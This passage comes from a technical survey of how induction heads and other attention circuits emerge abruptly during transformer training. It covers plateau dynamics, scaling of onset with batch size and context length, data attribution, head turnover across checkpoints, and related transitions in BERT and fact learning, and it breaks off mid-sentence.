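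The extra heads seem to make learning faster. Each head could learn the task when it was the only one active in the second layer, but the transition then came later. The head that learned fastest alone was also the first to emerge in the full network, but the second to emerge was among the slower ones alone. Previous-token heads were redundant too. Each of the model's three could support at least one of the strongest induction heads.

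### What the model learns during the plateau

A model on a plateau has usually learned a partial solution. Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, studied a labelling task with eight labelled items in each sequence and 32 possible labels. Before the transition, accuracy rose slowly from 1 in 32 towards 1 in 8 as the model learned to choose among the labels in the sequence. It did this partly by attending more to labels than to items.

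General attention to labels comes before the circuit but does not help cause it, at least in a minimal model that Reddy built. It could have been a necessary first step, because a model that already attends to labels has fewer positions to search. To test this, Reddy gave the minimal model's attention three adjustable parameters: one for attention to the previous token, one for matching, and one for attention to labels in general. When he fixed the last one at zero, the abrupt transition still happened.

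Reddy attributes the jump to nested functions. The induction head applies softmax to scores that depend on the output of an earlier softmax, in the previous-token head. A classifier then applies further nonlinear functions to the result. While the inner steps have little effect, changes to the outer ones barely alter the loss, and while the outer steps have little effect, changes to the inner ones barely alter it either. This creates a nearly flat region in the loss landscape that ends in a cliff. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) calculates a similar landscape for a model with two attention parameters, one per layer. The cliff lies where both are roughly 1, and beyond it is a second flat region where learning ends. This calculation assumes the rest of the model adjusts instantly to any change in attention.

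In some tasks the partial solution may also hold the model back. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. Every sequence comes from a new chain, so the model has to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. With $k$ possible symbols, the best estimate that symbol $j$ will follow symbol $i$ is

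$$\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}$$

where $N_i$ is the number of times that $i$ has been followed by anything so far, and $c_{ij}$ is the number of times that $j$ came next. If there are two symbols, and 1 has followed 2 on seven of eight occasions, the estimate is 8/10. A *statistical induction head* can make this estimate by attending to every symbol that came after an earlier 2. An ordinary induction head needs only one such match.

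The models went through three stages. They first gave each symbol the same probability, then predicted from how common each symbol was in the sequence, and finally used pairs of symbols. The second stage lasted a long time, and the change to the third was abrupt. On a harder version of the task, where each symbol depends on the previous two, they went through four stages.

Edelman and colleagues then trained models on chains where counting single symbols was no better than guessing. These models learned to use pairs much faster, without a long plateau, even when tested on the original chains. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* says that the simpler solution "may delay" the better one, although a workshop abstract of the paper drops the "may". The caution is justified, because changing the chains also changes the training signal for the previous-token head. In a simplified model,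 the researchers calculated that ordinary chains initially push the first layer to attend to the *current* symbol, and that this push is much weaker in the altered chains.

The same calculation shows the second layer moving towards its final form first, with the first layer following once it has a useful signal from the second. The evidence for this order was less clear in the full transformers. The order also seems to conflict with Howe's finding that previous-token heads come first in language models, but that finding is based on attention, while the calculation tracks parameters. Even if the second layer's parameters are nearly ready, its attention will look wrong until the first layer supplies the labels it needs, so a low prefix-matching score doesn't show that the induction head's parameters are still unformed. Previous-token heads may also develop early in language models because ordinary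 text gives them other uses.

### Why narrow attention is slow to learn

Both heads in the circuit have to put most of their attention on a single position. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) argue that this requirement alone can produce a plateau followed by a jump. Attention is nearly uniform at the start of training, so the relevant token in a 512-token sequence receives about 0.2% of it.

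Their simplest model has one attention layer and always needs to attend to the last of $T$ tokens. Each token is a vector of $d$ numbers, and the model also has to learn how to transform the relevant one into the correct answer. Let $w$ measure how far it has learned this transformation, and let $\Delta a$ be the amount by which the relevant token's attention score exceeds the others. Both start at zero, and early in training they grow at the rates

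$$\dot w \approx \frac{1+\Delta a}{\sqrt{d}\,T}, \qquad \dot{\Delta a} \approx \frac{w}{\sqrt{d}\,T}$$

At the start $w$ is zero, so attention doesn't change, because attending to the relevant token doesn't lower the loss until the model can use it. The transformation improves very slowly at first, learning from the little attention that the token already gets. As it improves, attending to the token starts to lower the loss, so attention to it increases, which strengthens the training signal for the transformation. The loss drops sharply once this feedback loop becomes strong enough.

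The equations also predict how long the plateau lasts. In simulations, its length was almost exactly proportional to the length of the sequence and to the square root of $d$. If the relevant token appeared $n$ times in the sequence, the plateau was $n$ times shorter. Zucchet and colleagues found similar trends in two-layer transformers with ordinary attention, but the exponents were different and depended on the optimiser and architecture, so the theory explains the direction of these effects better than their size.

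Repeating the same material across many training sequences also shortened the plateau. The model first learns the transformation for the repeated token. This is enough to draw attention to the right position, which helps the model learn the rest. But later learning is slower, and in more realistic models heavy repetition can lead to overfitting.

The researchers then applied the theory to a recall task that an induction circuit can solve. The circuit took longer to form when the sequence had more pairs or the vocabulary was larger. The vocabulary effect fits Singh and colleagues' finding about labels.

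### Predicting the onset from batch size and context length

Experiments on artificial tasks can explain a jump without predicting when it will happen in a language model. To study the timing, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider trained GPT-2-style models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text, varying the batch size and context length. They fitted a line with several bends to each model's prefix-matching score over training and took the first bend as the point when induction heads emerged. They also included public models with up to 7 billion parameters.

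The number of training tokens at emergence, $N$, closely followed

$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

where $B$ is the number of sequences in a batch and $C$ is the number of tokens in each sequence. The correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.986. Model size had no significant effect, so Aoyama and colleagues left it out of the equation. Here are two examples, the second with Pythia's settings:

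| Sequences per batch | Tokens per sequence | Tokens at emergence | Training steps at emergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,024 | 46 million | 2,800 |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 0.82 billion | 390 |

The second run needs 18 times as much text but only a seventh as many steps. Larger batches give a more accurate training signal at each step, but the benefit grows more slowly than the batch. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps by 23% and increases the amount of text by 55%. Batch size therefore explains much of the disagreement between published dates for the transition, and dates given in tokens are hard to interpret without it.

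Despite the high correlation, the equation can make sizeable errors in individual cases because the data cover a wide range. Howe found almost no prefix-matching in Pythia after 1.07 billion tokens of training, so the equation's estimate of the onset in Pythia is at least a quarter of a billion tokens too early. The equation also has no term for the learning rate, which affected the timing in Howe's experiments.

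The evidence on model size is weaker above 350 million parameters, because the larger models were public ones with fixed training settings and fewer early checkpoints. In the Pythia models that Howe examined, the whole transition falls between steps 512 and 1,000, so a difference in timing of less than a factor of two could go unnoticed. The results seem consistent across seeds, since three seeds for each of six combinations of batch size and context length gave similar onsets.

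With longer contexts, the transition happened after fewer training steps, whereas Zucchet and colleagues found that longer sequences delayed it. Aoyama and colleagues explain that a longer stretch of ordinary text contains more tokens per step and more repeated word pairs, which both help, but it also makes the relevant token harder to find. In Zucchet and colleagues' artificial task, longer sequences have only that disadvantage.

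A model that forms induction heads earlier isn't necessarily better. With contexts of 1,024 tokens, larger batches made induction heads form after fewer steps, but the final loss on new text improved only up to a batch size of 64 and then got worse.

### How often and how reliably word pairs repeat

An induction head is useful only if the text contains repeated pairs for it to continue. In Aoyama and colleagues' experiments, no induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. When they kept batch size and context length constant but selected text with more repetition, the prefix-matching score rose more steeply and reached a higher level. More repetition might also make induction heads emerge earlier, but the correlation with the point of emergence (−0.64) came from a small set of models and was not statistically significant.

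They then separated two aspects of repetition. Both concern a token A that appeared earlier in the text, followed by some other token B. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that repeat such an A, and *reliability* is the probability that B follows it again. They trained 60 models with different combinations of frequency and reliability, using artificial text based on the word pairs in real English.

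Reliability mattered more than frequency. Induction heads formed when frequency was 10% and reliability 90%, but not when the two values were swapped. In both cases 9% of tokens completed a repeated pair, but after the swap, a head that predicted B after every repeated A would be wrong nine times out of ten.

The boundary between success and failure is roughly

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

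On this line, the fitted model predicts a final prefix-matching score of 0.5. The required reliability is 37% at a frequency of 10% and 89% at a frequency of 1%. Some models just below the line still formed induction heads.

In a further experiment on fully artificial text, repetition alone did not produce clear induction heads, as measured by the prefix-matching score, when each token was otherwise independent of the one before it. This was true even when the frequency and reliability of repetition were both 90%, though some of these models showed partial induction-like behaviour on other measures. Two properties of natural language, a few very common words and groups of words with similar uses, made a difference only near the boundary, where one combination of settings produced induction heads only when the text had both properties.

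### Is there a triggering batch?

A sudden change might have a sudden cause, such as a batch of unusually repetitive text that sets off the transition. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the training examples that contributed most to induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They estimated the influence of each example $z$ on a head as

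$$I(z) = -\nabla L(z)^{\top}\,\hat H^{-1}\,\nabla f$$

$\nabla L(z)$ measures how the loss on that example changes with the head's parameters, and $\nabla f$ does the same for the head's score on a test of induction. $\hat H$ approximates the curvature of the loss. A positive influence means giving the example more weight in training should strengthen the head.

The most influential examples contained highly repetitive text, such as computer code, LaTeX, database entries and strings of meaningless characters. The top 10% of examples accounted for up to half of the total influence. To check the estimates, the researchers retrained models over the period when the heads form. Ignoring the most influential examples (at most 10% of the total) delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating those examples made the heads form sooner. Ignoring or duplicating random examples had little effect.

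The influential examples were spread evenly over training rather than concentrated around the transition, so their unequal influence does not show that particular examples triggered it. Chen, Luo and Pan also replaced data in steps 1,400 to 1,500, when the head was forming, with influential examples from steps 1,000–1,100, 1,300–1,400 or 1,900–2,000. All three sets worked better than random replacements. If the transition had depended on a special batch at the right moment, examples from other times should not have been so effective.

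In another test they ignored a random 95% of the training examples in the window, and the induction score still increased. A single triggering example would have had only a 5% chance of being kept. They describe the increase only as "non-trivial", so the test doesn't show that the head formed at its normal speed. Aoyama and colleagues' work makes the result less surprising, because 5% of a Pythia batch is still about 50 sequences, or 100,000 tokens, six times as much text per step as in the smaller example above.

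Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that induction heads form by "steady accumulation" and that the transition occurs once the model has seen a critical number of tokens. Steady accumulation is well supported, but the number of tokens can't be the whole explanation, since Aoyama and colleagues found that the critical number varies greatly with batch size. The two studies also disagree about timing. Steps 1,400 to 1,500 correspond to about 3 billion tokens, over three times the equation's prediction for Pythia. Part of the gap may arise because a head can keep strengthening long after it emerges. The attribution experiments also concentrated on the 14-million-parameter model, which is smaller than any that Aoyama and colleagues trained.

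In the retraining experiments, data that strengthened induction heads also improved the in-context learning score, and removing that data made the score worse. Repetitive text might also teach a model to use context in other ways, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out such confounding factors.

### Competition between circuits

A model can also predict a repeated pair without induction. If "Turing" usually follows "Alan", the model can memorise the pair and ignore the context. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this memorisation affects the induction circuit in a simplified two-layer transformer.

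They proved that if such a model starts within a particular set of 28 directions in its parameter space, training keeps it there on average. In experiments, only four of the directions mattered much. Three formed the induction circuit and corresponded closely to Singh and colleagues' subcircuits. The fourth stored memorised pairs and grew first, because it can reduce the loss without depending on any other part.

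Once the model has memorised the common pairs, it makes few errors on them, so they provide almost no signal for learning induction. The remaining signal is a fraction

$$f_r + (1-f_r)f_v$$

of what it would otherwise be. Here $f_r$ is the share of predictions that involve rare tokens, which the model can't memorise, and $f_v$ is how often a common token has something other than its usual continuation. If both are 10%, the induction circuit gets only 19% of its normal signal and forms later. Repeating the relevant pair within a sequence increases the signal roughly in proportion to the number of repetitions. The proofs rely on idealised data and a large vocabulary, but the predicted order fits earlier findings that language models learn common word pairs before they form induction heads.

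*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* finds that the parts of a small transformer that memorise and the parts that generalise are largely independent. This does not have to conflict with Musat and colleagues, because two circuits with separate parameters can still affect each other through the loss. Each learns only from errors that the other hasn't already removed. This competition can also run the other way, as in Reddy's experiments, where memorisation stopped once the induction circuit had brought the loss close to zero.

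Different induction circuits can also compete. In a transformer with three layers and one head per layer, an induction circuit can use any of three pairs of heads. Musat and colleagues varied two of the starting parameters and recorded which circuit formed. The boundary was sharp between the circuit in layers 2 and 3 and the other two circuits, which both need layer 1 to supply the previous token. The boundary between those two was less sharp because they can develop together.

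The winning circuit was hard to predict from the starting values. A large starting value for the matching parameter in layers 2 and 3 generally favoured the circuit in those layers. But it also helped the circuit in layers 1 and 2, perhaps because the large value held back the circuit in layers 1 and 3. So although induction heads seem to emerge at about the same time across seeds, which heads become induction heads can depend on small differences at the start.

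### Which parts are gradual and which are sudden

Data useful for learning induction arrive at a steady rate, and the circuit's parameters begin to move in the right direction during the plateau, when the loss hardly changes. Matching and copying each have fairly smooth learning curves when the rest of the circuit is already in place.

In ordinary training, both the loss and the parts of the circuit change suddenly. In the example with three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$ take 90 units of time to reach 0.1 and fewer than 10 more to reach 0.9. Reddy observed the same pattern in a trained network, where attention to the previous token and attention to the correct label both rose sharply at the transition. The changes in the circuit and the loss are still continuous, so closely spaced checkpoints would show intermediate values.

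Language models may differ in one respect, because their previous-token heads are already fairly strong before induction begins. When Singh and colleagues supplied a previous-token head from the start of training, the remaining drop in loss became sharper. If their result carries over to language models, the sudden stage is mainly matching and copying developing together. Researchers could test this by clamping a previous-token head while training a model on ordinary text.

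## Following attention heads from checkpoint to checkpoint

Because researchers know what an induction head does, they can test every head in a model for that behaviour at each saved checkpoint. They mainly use three measurements. The *prefix-matching score* measures where a head attends, *logit attribution* measures which tokens its output favours, and *associative recall* measures whether the whole model predicts the right token. These measurements can place the same transition at different checkpoints. A graph of the highest score in the model can also hide a change in which heads produce the behaviour.

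### Where a head looks

To calculate the prefix-matching score, researchers write out $n$ random tokens twice. They record how much attention the head pays from each token in the second copy to the token that induction would copy, and take the average:

$$\text{PS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n}A_{i,\,i-n+1}$$

Here $A_{i,j}$ is the head's attention from position $i$ to position $j$. The earlier occurrence of the token at position $i$ is at $i-n$, so the target is one position after that. For the sequence A B C A B C, a head might give these results:

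| Current position and token | Target position and token | Attention to the target |
|---|---|---|
| 4: A | 2: B | 0.8 |
| 5: B | 3: C | 0.7 |
| 6: C | 4: A | 0.6 |

Its score is the average, 0.7.

Aoyama and colleagues normally use 50 random tokens, for which a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014. Chance scores are much higher in short texts, which have fewer positions to attend to. The researchers simulated random attention and estimated that a score must reach 0.16 with 16 tokens of context, or 0.72 with four, to be distinguishable from chance at the 1% level.

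The test text should also begin with the special token that marks the start of a document. Olsson and colleagues left it out of one test by mistake, and report that some heads got abnormally low scores as a result, even though they match prefixes in real text.

In small models without MLPs, the prefix-matching score correlated well with a number calculated from the weight matrices that compare the current token with the previous-token label. But a high score shows only that a head finds the right token. In the tested models with more than 16 layers, a few heads found the token and then made it less likely to be predicted.

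### What a head writes

To make a prediction, a transformer multiplies the residual stream by an *unembedding* matrix, $W_U$. This gives each token in the vocabulary a number called a *logit*, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum of what every component has written, researchers can apply the same matrix to one head's output, $o_t$:

$$c = W_U\,o_t$$

The vector $c$ contains the head's direct contribution to every logit. Adding the same amount to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers first subtract the average contribution. If a head adds 5 to the logit of the right token and 4 to every other, its useful contribution is about 1. Logit attribution then compares the head's positive contribution to the right token with its positive contributions to the other tokens in the test sequence. A head that copied all of these tokens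 equally would therefore score poorly.

This measure misses any effect that passes through later layers. A previous-token head may contribute almost nothing directly to the correct token's logit, even though the induction head depends on its output to attend to the right position.

Logit attribution and prefix matching usually rise together, but some models that Aoyama and colleagues trained on highly repetitive artificial text had heads with high logit attribution and low prefix-matching scores. These heads might perform the same function through a different mechanism, but the researchers did not identify one.

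### Why recall accuracy rises last

Associative-recall accuracy is the share of tokens in the second copy that the model ranks as most likely to come next. It measures the whole model's output, so it can't show which heads are responsible.

Accuracy also doesn't reflect any progress until the right token ranks first. Suppose the model's other components put a wrong token 3.5 logits ahead. If an induction head's contribution to the right token's logit grows from 1 to 2 to 3, accuracy stays at zero, and it rises only when the contribution exceeds 3.5. Aoyama and colleagues point out that the right token could move from last place among 50,257 to second without changing accuracy.

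They therefore also record the correct token's average rank. A model trained with 512 sequences per batch seemed from its accuracy to have failed to learn recall, but the correct token's average rank improved abruptly.

Accuracy can lag far behind the other measures of induction. Aoyama and colleagues fitted their equation for the onset of induction to each measure separately. With batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, the estimated onset was roughly 3,000 steps for prefix matching, logit attribution and average rank, but about 9,000 for accuracy. With Pythia's much larger batches, all four estimates were between about 320 and 450 steps.

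### Turning a curve into a date

A rising curve has no single obvious starting point. Aoyama and colleagues approximate each curve with three connected straight lines, for the flat stretch, the steep rise and the final plateau. One way to write this is

$$f(t)=a+b_1t+b_2\max(0,\,t-k_1)+b_3\max(0,\,t-k_2)$$

where $t$ is the training step and the lines meet at $k_1$ and $k_2$. The fit finds the values that bring the lines closest to the measured scores. The first bend, $k_1$, is the emergence date, and the slope after it measures how steep the rise is.

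Other methods give later dates for the same run. Suppose a score stays at 0.02 until step 1,000, rises steadily to 0.82 at step 2,000 and then levels off. The first bend is at step 1,000, but the score doesn't pass a cutoff of 0.5 until step 1,600. For their BERT models, Chen and colleagues used the steepest point of the curve, which is near the middle of a typical S-shaped rise. Two papers can therefore report different dates for the same data.

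Using the first bend avoids relying on a cutoff or on how high the score eventually gets. But the method assumes the curve has three stages and will usually return a date for a gradual rise too, so researchers also need to report the slope. It also can't make up for missing checkpoints. Aoyama and colleagues saved one every 10 million tokens between 10 and 100 million, and then only every 100 million. For the six training set-ups they repeated with three seeds, the standard deviation of the date was between about 2% and 16%.

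### A screen for every head

In a preprint from June 2026, Xu followed all the attention heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for each token. The paper describes ten checkpoints per model, from early to late training, although its list of limitations gives eight for OLMoE. Each model comes from one training run.

The test consists of 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each contains a random pair, A B, and later a second A, with other tokens before and between them. Xu measures how each head distributes its attention from the second A, and calculates a *selectivity* for each of six patterns:

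$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\text{attention to the target}}{\text{average attention to other positions}}$$

The target for an induction head is the B after the first A, while for a *duplicate-token head* it is the first A itself. The other targets are the previous token, the first token in the sequence, the current token and nearby tokens. If a head gives 20% of its attention to the B and spreads the other 80% over 200 positions, those positions average 0.4% each. The head's induction selectivity is 50, because 20% is 50 times that average. The threshold for including a head in the induction circuit is a selectivity of 50, and the threshold for previous-token heads is 100.

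These thresholds are far above chance. Xu calculated selectivity for randomly chosen targets in Pythia, and 99% of the results were below about 2 at each of the five checkpoints tested. At the end of training, 33 of Pythia's 128 heads exceeded this noise level for induction, but the final circuit contains only three. The size of the circuit therefore depends heavily on the threshold.

In OLMo, one of the final circuit's three heads passes the threshold by 2 billion tokens, a second by 10 billion, and the third only at the last checkpoint, after about 3 trillion. Xu reports that two-thirds of the final circuit is in place after 0.3–2% of training in all three models. In Pythia and OLMo this means two heads out of three, so one head more or less would change the result considerably.

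### How many directions a head uses

Xu also measures how varied each head's output is, whatever its attention pattern. The head's outputs at the second A, one from each of the 2,000 sequences, form a matrix. A standard decomposition finds the main directions in these outputs and a singular value, $\sigma_i$, for each. The square of $\sigma_i$ measures how much of the output lies in that direction, and the *participation ratio* is

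$$\text{PR}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}$$

If all the output lies in one direction, the ratio is 1. If it is spread evenly over four directions, the ratio is 4. If one of the four directions has 70% and the others have 10% each, it is about 2.6. (Many papers use the same name for a different formula, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, so their values are not directly comparable.)

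A high participation ratio doesn't show that a head does induction. An induction head's output should use many directions because the head has to copy many different tokens, but the same is true of any head whose output depends on the content of the text.

The main example is L4·H4, head 4 in layer 4 of Pythia 1B (numbering both from zero). It has the highest induction selectivity in the finished model:

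| Training tokens (billions) | Participation ratio | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.3 | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 21 | 35.6 | 150.7 |
| 80 | 26.4 | 147.9 |
| 300 | 28.3 | 181.6 |

The participation ratio has already jumped at 0.54 billion training tokens, but induction selectivity is still below the threshold at 1.07 billion and has passed it by 6.3 billion. Xu describes this as a roughly twelvefold lead in tokens.

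The actual lead may be much shorter, because this series has no checkpoint between 1.07 and 6.3 billion tokens. In a separate measurement at 2.1 billion tokens, the most selective head in Pythia had already reached 125. Xu doesn't name that head, but if it was L4·H4, the lead was at most about fourfold. This would also fit the jump in prefix matching that Howe found between 1.07 and 2.1 billion tokens.

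The meaning of the early jump is also unclear. At 0.54 billion tokens the head's induction selectivity was 0.2, so it attended to the target only a fifth as much as to other positions. Its participation ratio then halved before rising again. The head may have been doing something unrelated to induction at first, rather than forming an early version of the circuit.

The participation ratio rose at or before the induction threshold in all ten final induction heads that Xu sampled across the three models. Because the sample included only heads that became induction heads, it can't show how often the signal is a false alarm. The ratio also rises before heads become attention sinks, typically two to four checkpoints earlier. Xu acknowledges that ranking heads by this signal doesn't pick out the induction heads and recommends using it together with the selectivity screen.

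### The heads change after the circuit forms

The screen would miss some of the heads that do induction early in training if it followed only those in the finished model. Xu therefore tested every head separately at each checkpoint and compared the first set of heads to pass the induction threshold with the final set. The overlap is a Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. It was 0.33 in Pythia, 0.33 in OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. Combined with other figures in the paper, these values imply the following counts:

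| Model | Only in the first set | In both sets | Only in the final set | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2/6 |
| OLMo 1B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2/7 |

Different changes can produce similar overlaps between the early and later sets of induction heads. In Pythia and OLMoE, early induction heads lost the pattern and other heads developed it. In OLMo, the first head kept the pattern and two more developed it, so the overlap is low because heads were added, not because the first was replaced.

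Some of the changes were too large to be fluctuations around the threshold. In OLMoE, the two most selective heads in the first set fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1, and another head rose from 25 to 165. When Xu varied the threshold between 30 and 100, the overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5. The training runs were not repeated with other seeds, so the result doesn't show how much turnover is typical or which heads would change in another run.

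The circuit may keep working through this turnover because, as Singh and colleagues found in small models, several heads can do induction at once. A graph of the highest prefix-matching score at each checkpoint would show an early rise and then a plateau, even if the head with the highest score had changed several times.

Tigges and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, likewise find that algorithms stay stable while the heads that carry them out change. This would help interpretability, because an explanation of the algorithm could remain correct after a list of its heads was out of date. Xu's study shows only that the ability persists while attention patterns move between heads. It doesn't trace what the heads pass to one another, so the algorithm could also have changed.

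### Some former induction heads still matter

A head that no longer attends to the induction target might still help the model do induction in another way. To test this, Xu zeroed the output of selected heads and measured the change in accuracy on the test sequences, again with random heads from the same layers as controls.

The choice of ablation method affects what such a test can detect. Olsson and colleagues used *pattern-preserving* ablation for their main results. They ran the model once to record every head's attention pattern, then ran it again with those patterns fixed and one head's output removed. This method misses much of what a previous-token head does, because that head works by changing where a later head attends. Xu doesn't describe freezing the patterns, and zeroing a head's output in an ordinary run also lets the attention of later heads change.

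The results, in percentage points of accuracy, were:

| Heads removed | Change when the circuit first formed | Change at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: three early heads that became attention sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia: final induction circuit | – | −3.8 |
| OLMoE: early heads that lost the induction pattern | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: L6·H1, which became a duplicate-token head | – | −3.1 |
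| OLMoE: L10·H2, which became an attention sink | – | −0.3 |
| OLMoE: L3·H15, a duplicate-token head throughout | – | −3.2 |

The early Pythia heads contributed to induction when the circuit formed but not at the end. In OLMoE, L6·H1 still contributed even though its induction selectivity had fallen from 156 to 1. Xu concludes that whether a head stays in the circuit depends on its new role, since heads that become sinks leave and those that become duplicate-token heads remain. The comparison between L6·H1 and L10·H2 supports this because both are in the same model. But only OLMoE had heads that became duplicate-token heads, so this change may be peculiar to that model or run.

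Xu says duplicate-token heads remain important because finding the earlier A is a step in induction. This is true of the position-based circuit that seems to exist in GPT-2, but not of the standard circuit, whose induction head attends directly to the token labeled "preceded by A". OLMoE might use something like the position-based circuit, or its duplicate-token heads might help in some other way. Ablation shows that the model depends on these heads, but not which explanation is correct.

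The size of the effects is also hard to interpret. At the end of training, the models predicted the right token in only about 4–5% of the test sequences, so a loss of 3 or 4 points is most of their accuracy. Accuracy must have been at least 10% when the circuits formed, because removing the early heads reduced it by 10 points. A smaller drop at the end therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a group of heads accounts for a smaller share of the accuracy. Xu compares the final results with four to eight random control groups to allow for noise, but so few controls give only a rough estimate of it.

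L3·H15 shows why these methods depend on knowing the circuit beforehand. Its induction selectivity never exceeded 1, so an induction screen would reject it at every checkpoint, yet removing it did about as much damage as removing L6·H1. Xu found it because duplicate-token attention was one of the six patterns on the list. Ablating every head at every checkpoint could reveal other missed heads, but this takes far more computation, and researchers would still need to know which ability to test.

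## Other abrupt changes with a known mechanism

Researchers have traced several other abrupt changes to particular attention patterns. Without these cases, induction heads would be a poor guide to how models learn. Some of the changes closely resemble the formation of induction heads. In others, a slow change inside the model has a sudden effect. Still others may look sudden only because the checkpoints are far apart.

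### Syntactic attention in BERT

The closest parallel is the syntactic attention that Chen and colleagues studied in BERT. They found the attention head that best follows each grammatical relation, such as adjective to noun, and counted how often that head's strongest attention fell between a word and its grammatical parent, the word it modifies. This score levelled off while the loss was still falling steeply, and accuracy on grammar improved during the second part of the drop. The apparently single drop in loss therefore contains two changes, first in the attention heads and then in behaviour.

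The drop covers steps 20,000 to 30,000, or about 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens. This is within the window Olsson and colleagues gave for induction heads, but the match may mean little, because BERT learns only from the 15% of tokens that are hidden and the timing of such events depends on batch size. The two changes pass some of the usual checks for artefacts. They appeared on continuous measures, and they remained when the researchers plotted them against the overall size of the parameters instead of training steps.

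Penalising syntactic attention throughout training removed both changes. A short temporary penalty made the rise in syntactic attention earlier and larger, while a longer one made it later and smaller. If the penalty lasted long enough for the model to adopt the rival strategy, the sharp rise never came. Chen and colleagues conclude that BERT cannot go through the syntactic transition after the rival one. This competition is stronger than the one between memorisation and induction, where memorised word pairs delay the induction circuit but do not prevent it.

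Rewarding syntactic attention throughout training did not improve the model's grammar and lowered its average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, from 74% to 59%. Penalizing syntactic attention in the first 3,000 steps gave a small benefit, but this was no longer significant after longer training.

These results show that syntactic attention matters while BERT is learning, but it is less clear whether trained models still rely on such heads. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) tested the smallest version of GPT-2, in which earlier researchers had found four heads that attend from verbs to their subjects. They used sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", where "blooming" fits "flower" and "made" fits "bed". At the verb, they forced all four heads to attend only to the non-subject noun, here "bed".

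The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72 on a scale where 1 means the model treats "flower" as the subject and 0 means it treats "bed" as the subject, so the model still favoured the true subject. The intervention had a significantly larger effect than the same intervention on four random heads on one measure, but not on another. Other parts of the model may carry the same information, or the heads may be vestigial. Timkey and Linzen could not test the second possibility because GPT-2 has no public checkpoints from training. They propose repeating the experiment on Pythia.

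### Recalling facts

It is harder to identify one moment in training when a model learns facts about people. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer transformer with 44 million parameters on short biographies of invented people, each giving six facts, including birthplace, university and employer. They tested the model on sentences worded differently from the ones it had seen about that person, so it couldn't succeed by repeating a memorised sentence.

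The model soon learned how common each answer was. Its loss then plateaued at the lowest level achievable from these frequencies alone, without information about any individual. If birthplaces were spread evenly over 200 cities, for example, that level would be ln 200, or about 5.3 nats. The model began to connect people with their facts only after this plateau.

Earlier research suggests that recall has three parts:

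1. Attention in an early layer gathers the parts of a name at its last token.
2. MLPs use the combined name to look up facts about the person.
3. Attention in a late layer selects the fact that the sentence asks for and moves it to where the model has to predict it.

Without the third part, an error in predicting the birthplace gives little useful training signal at the name, where the model needs to store the fact. As with the induction circuit, one part can't learn much until another is in place. The name-gathering part appeared within a few hundred steps, perhaps because it also helped the model predict which sentence would come next in this dataset. Attention from the predicted fact back to the name grew throughout the plateau.

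To test whether the missing attention caused the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues saved checkpoints of one model, then trained a second from scratch, replacing its attention patterns with those of a saved checkpoint. With patterns from after the plateau, the second model had no plateau. Patterns from later in the plateau helped more than earlier ones. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model, probably because the first model was then attending to the type of fact (such as "is a native of") and neglecting the name.

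This is good evidence that the state of the attention heads controls when fact learning begins, but attention may not be the whole explanation. The same three stages occurred in recurrent networks, which pass information along the text without attention heads. The plateau's length was also nearly proportional to the number of people in the data. A model needs several examples of the same person to learn that the facts stay the same, and this takes longer when there are more people.

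When some people appeared more often than others, the plateau was shorter, but the model learned about the rare ones more slowly. Changing the balance during training gave the best results. In this example, the attention circuit and the knowledge that follows both develop gradually, and only the start of learning is abrupt.

### Several circuits in succession

An induction head can copy an answer only if the answer is in the text. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) presents a problem in which the answer is usually missing from the text. It defines three tasks, each of which assigns labels to items in its own way. A sequence shows four items with their labels under one task, then a different fifth item. The model has to infer the task and recall the fifth item's label under that task.

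They trained a small transformer with two attention layers and one head in each. Its accuracy rose in three steps, with a different pattern of attention at each one:

| Accuracy | First layer | Second layer | What the model uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | Attends to the fifth item | Attends to the fifth item | Memorised labels only |
| About 75% | Attends to the example labels | Attends to the fifth item | Memorised labels and the example labels |
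| 100% | Joins each example item to its label | Attends to the joined examples | Everything in the sequence |

The second circuit is surprising because it ignores which item each label belongs to. Minegishi and colleagues explain its success with a simpler version that has two tasks and a different label for every item. Suppose that the fifth item has label X in the first task and Y in the second. If Y appears among the examples, it must belong to another item, so the answer is X. With $K$ items to draw from, the four examples contain the wrong label with probability

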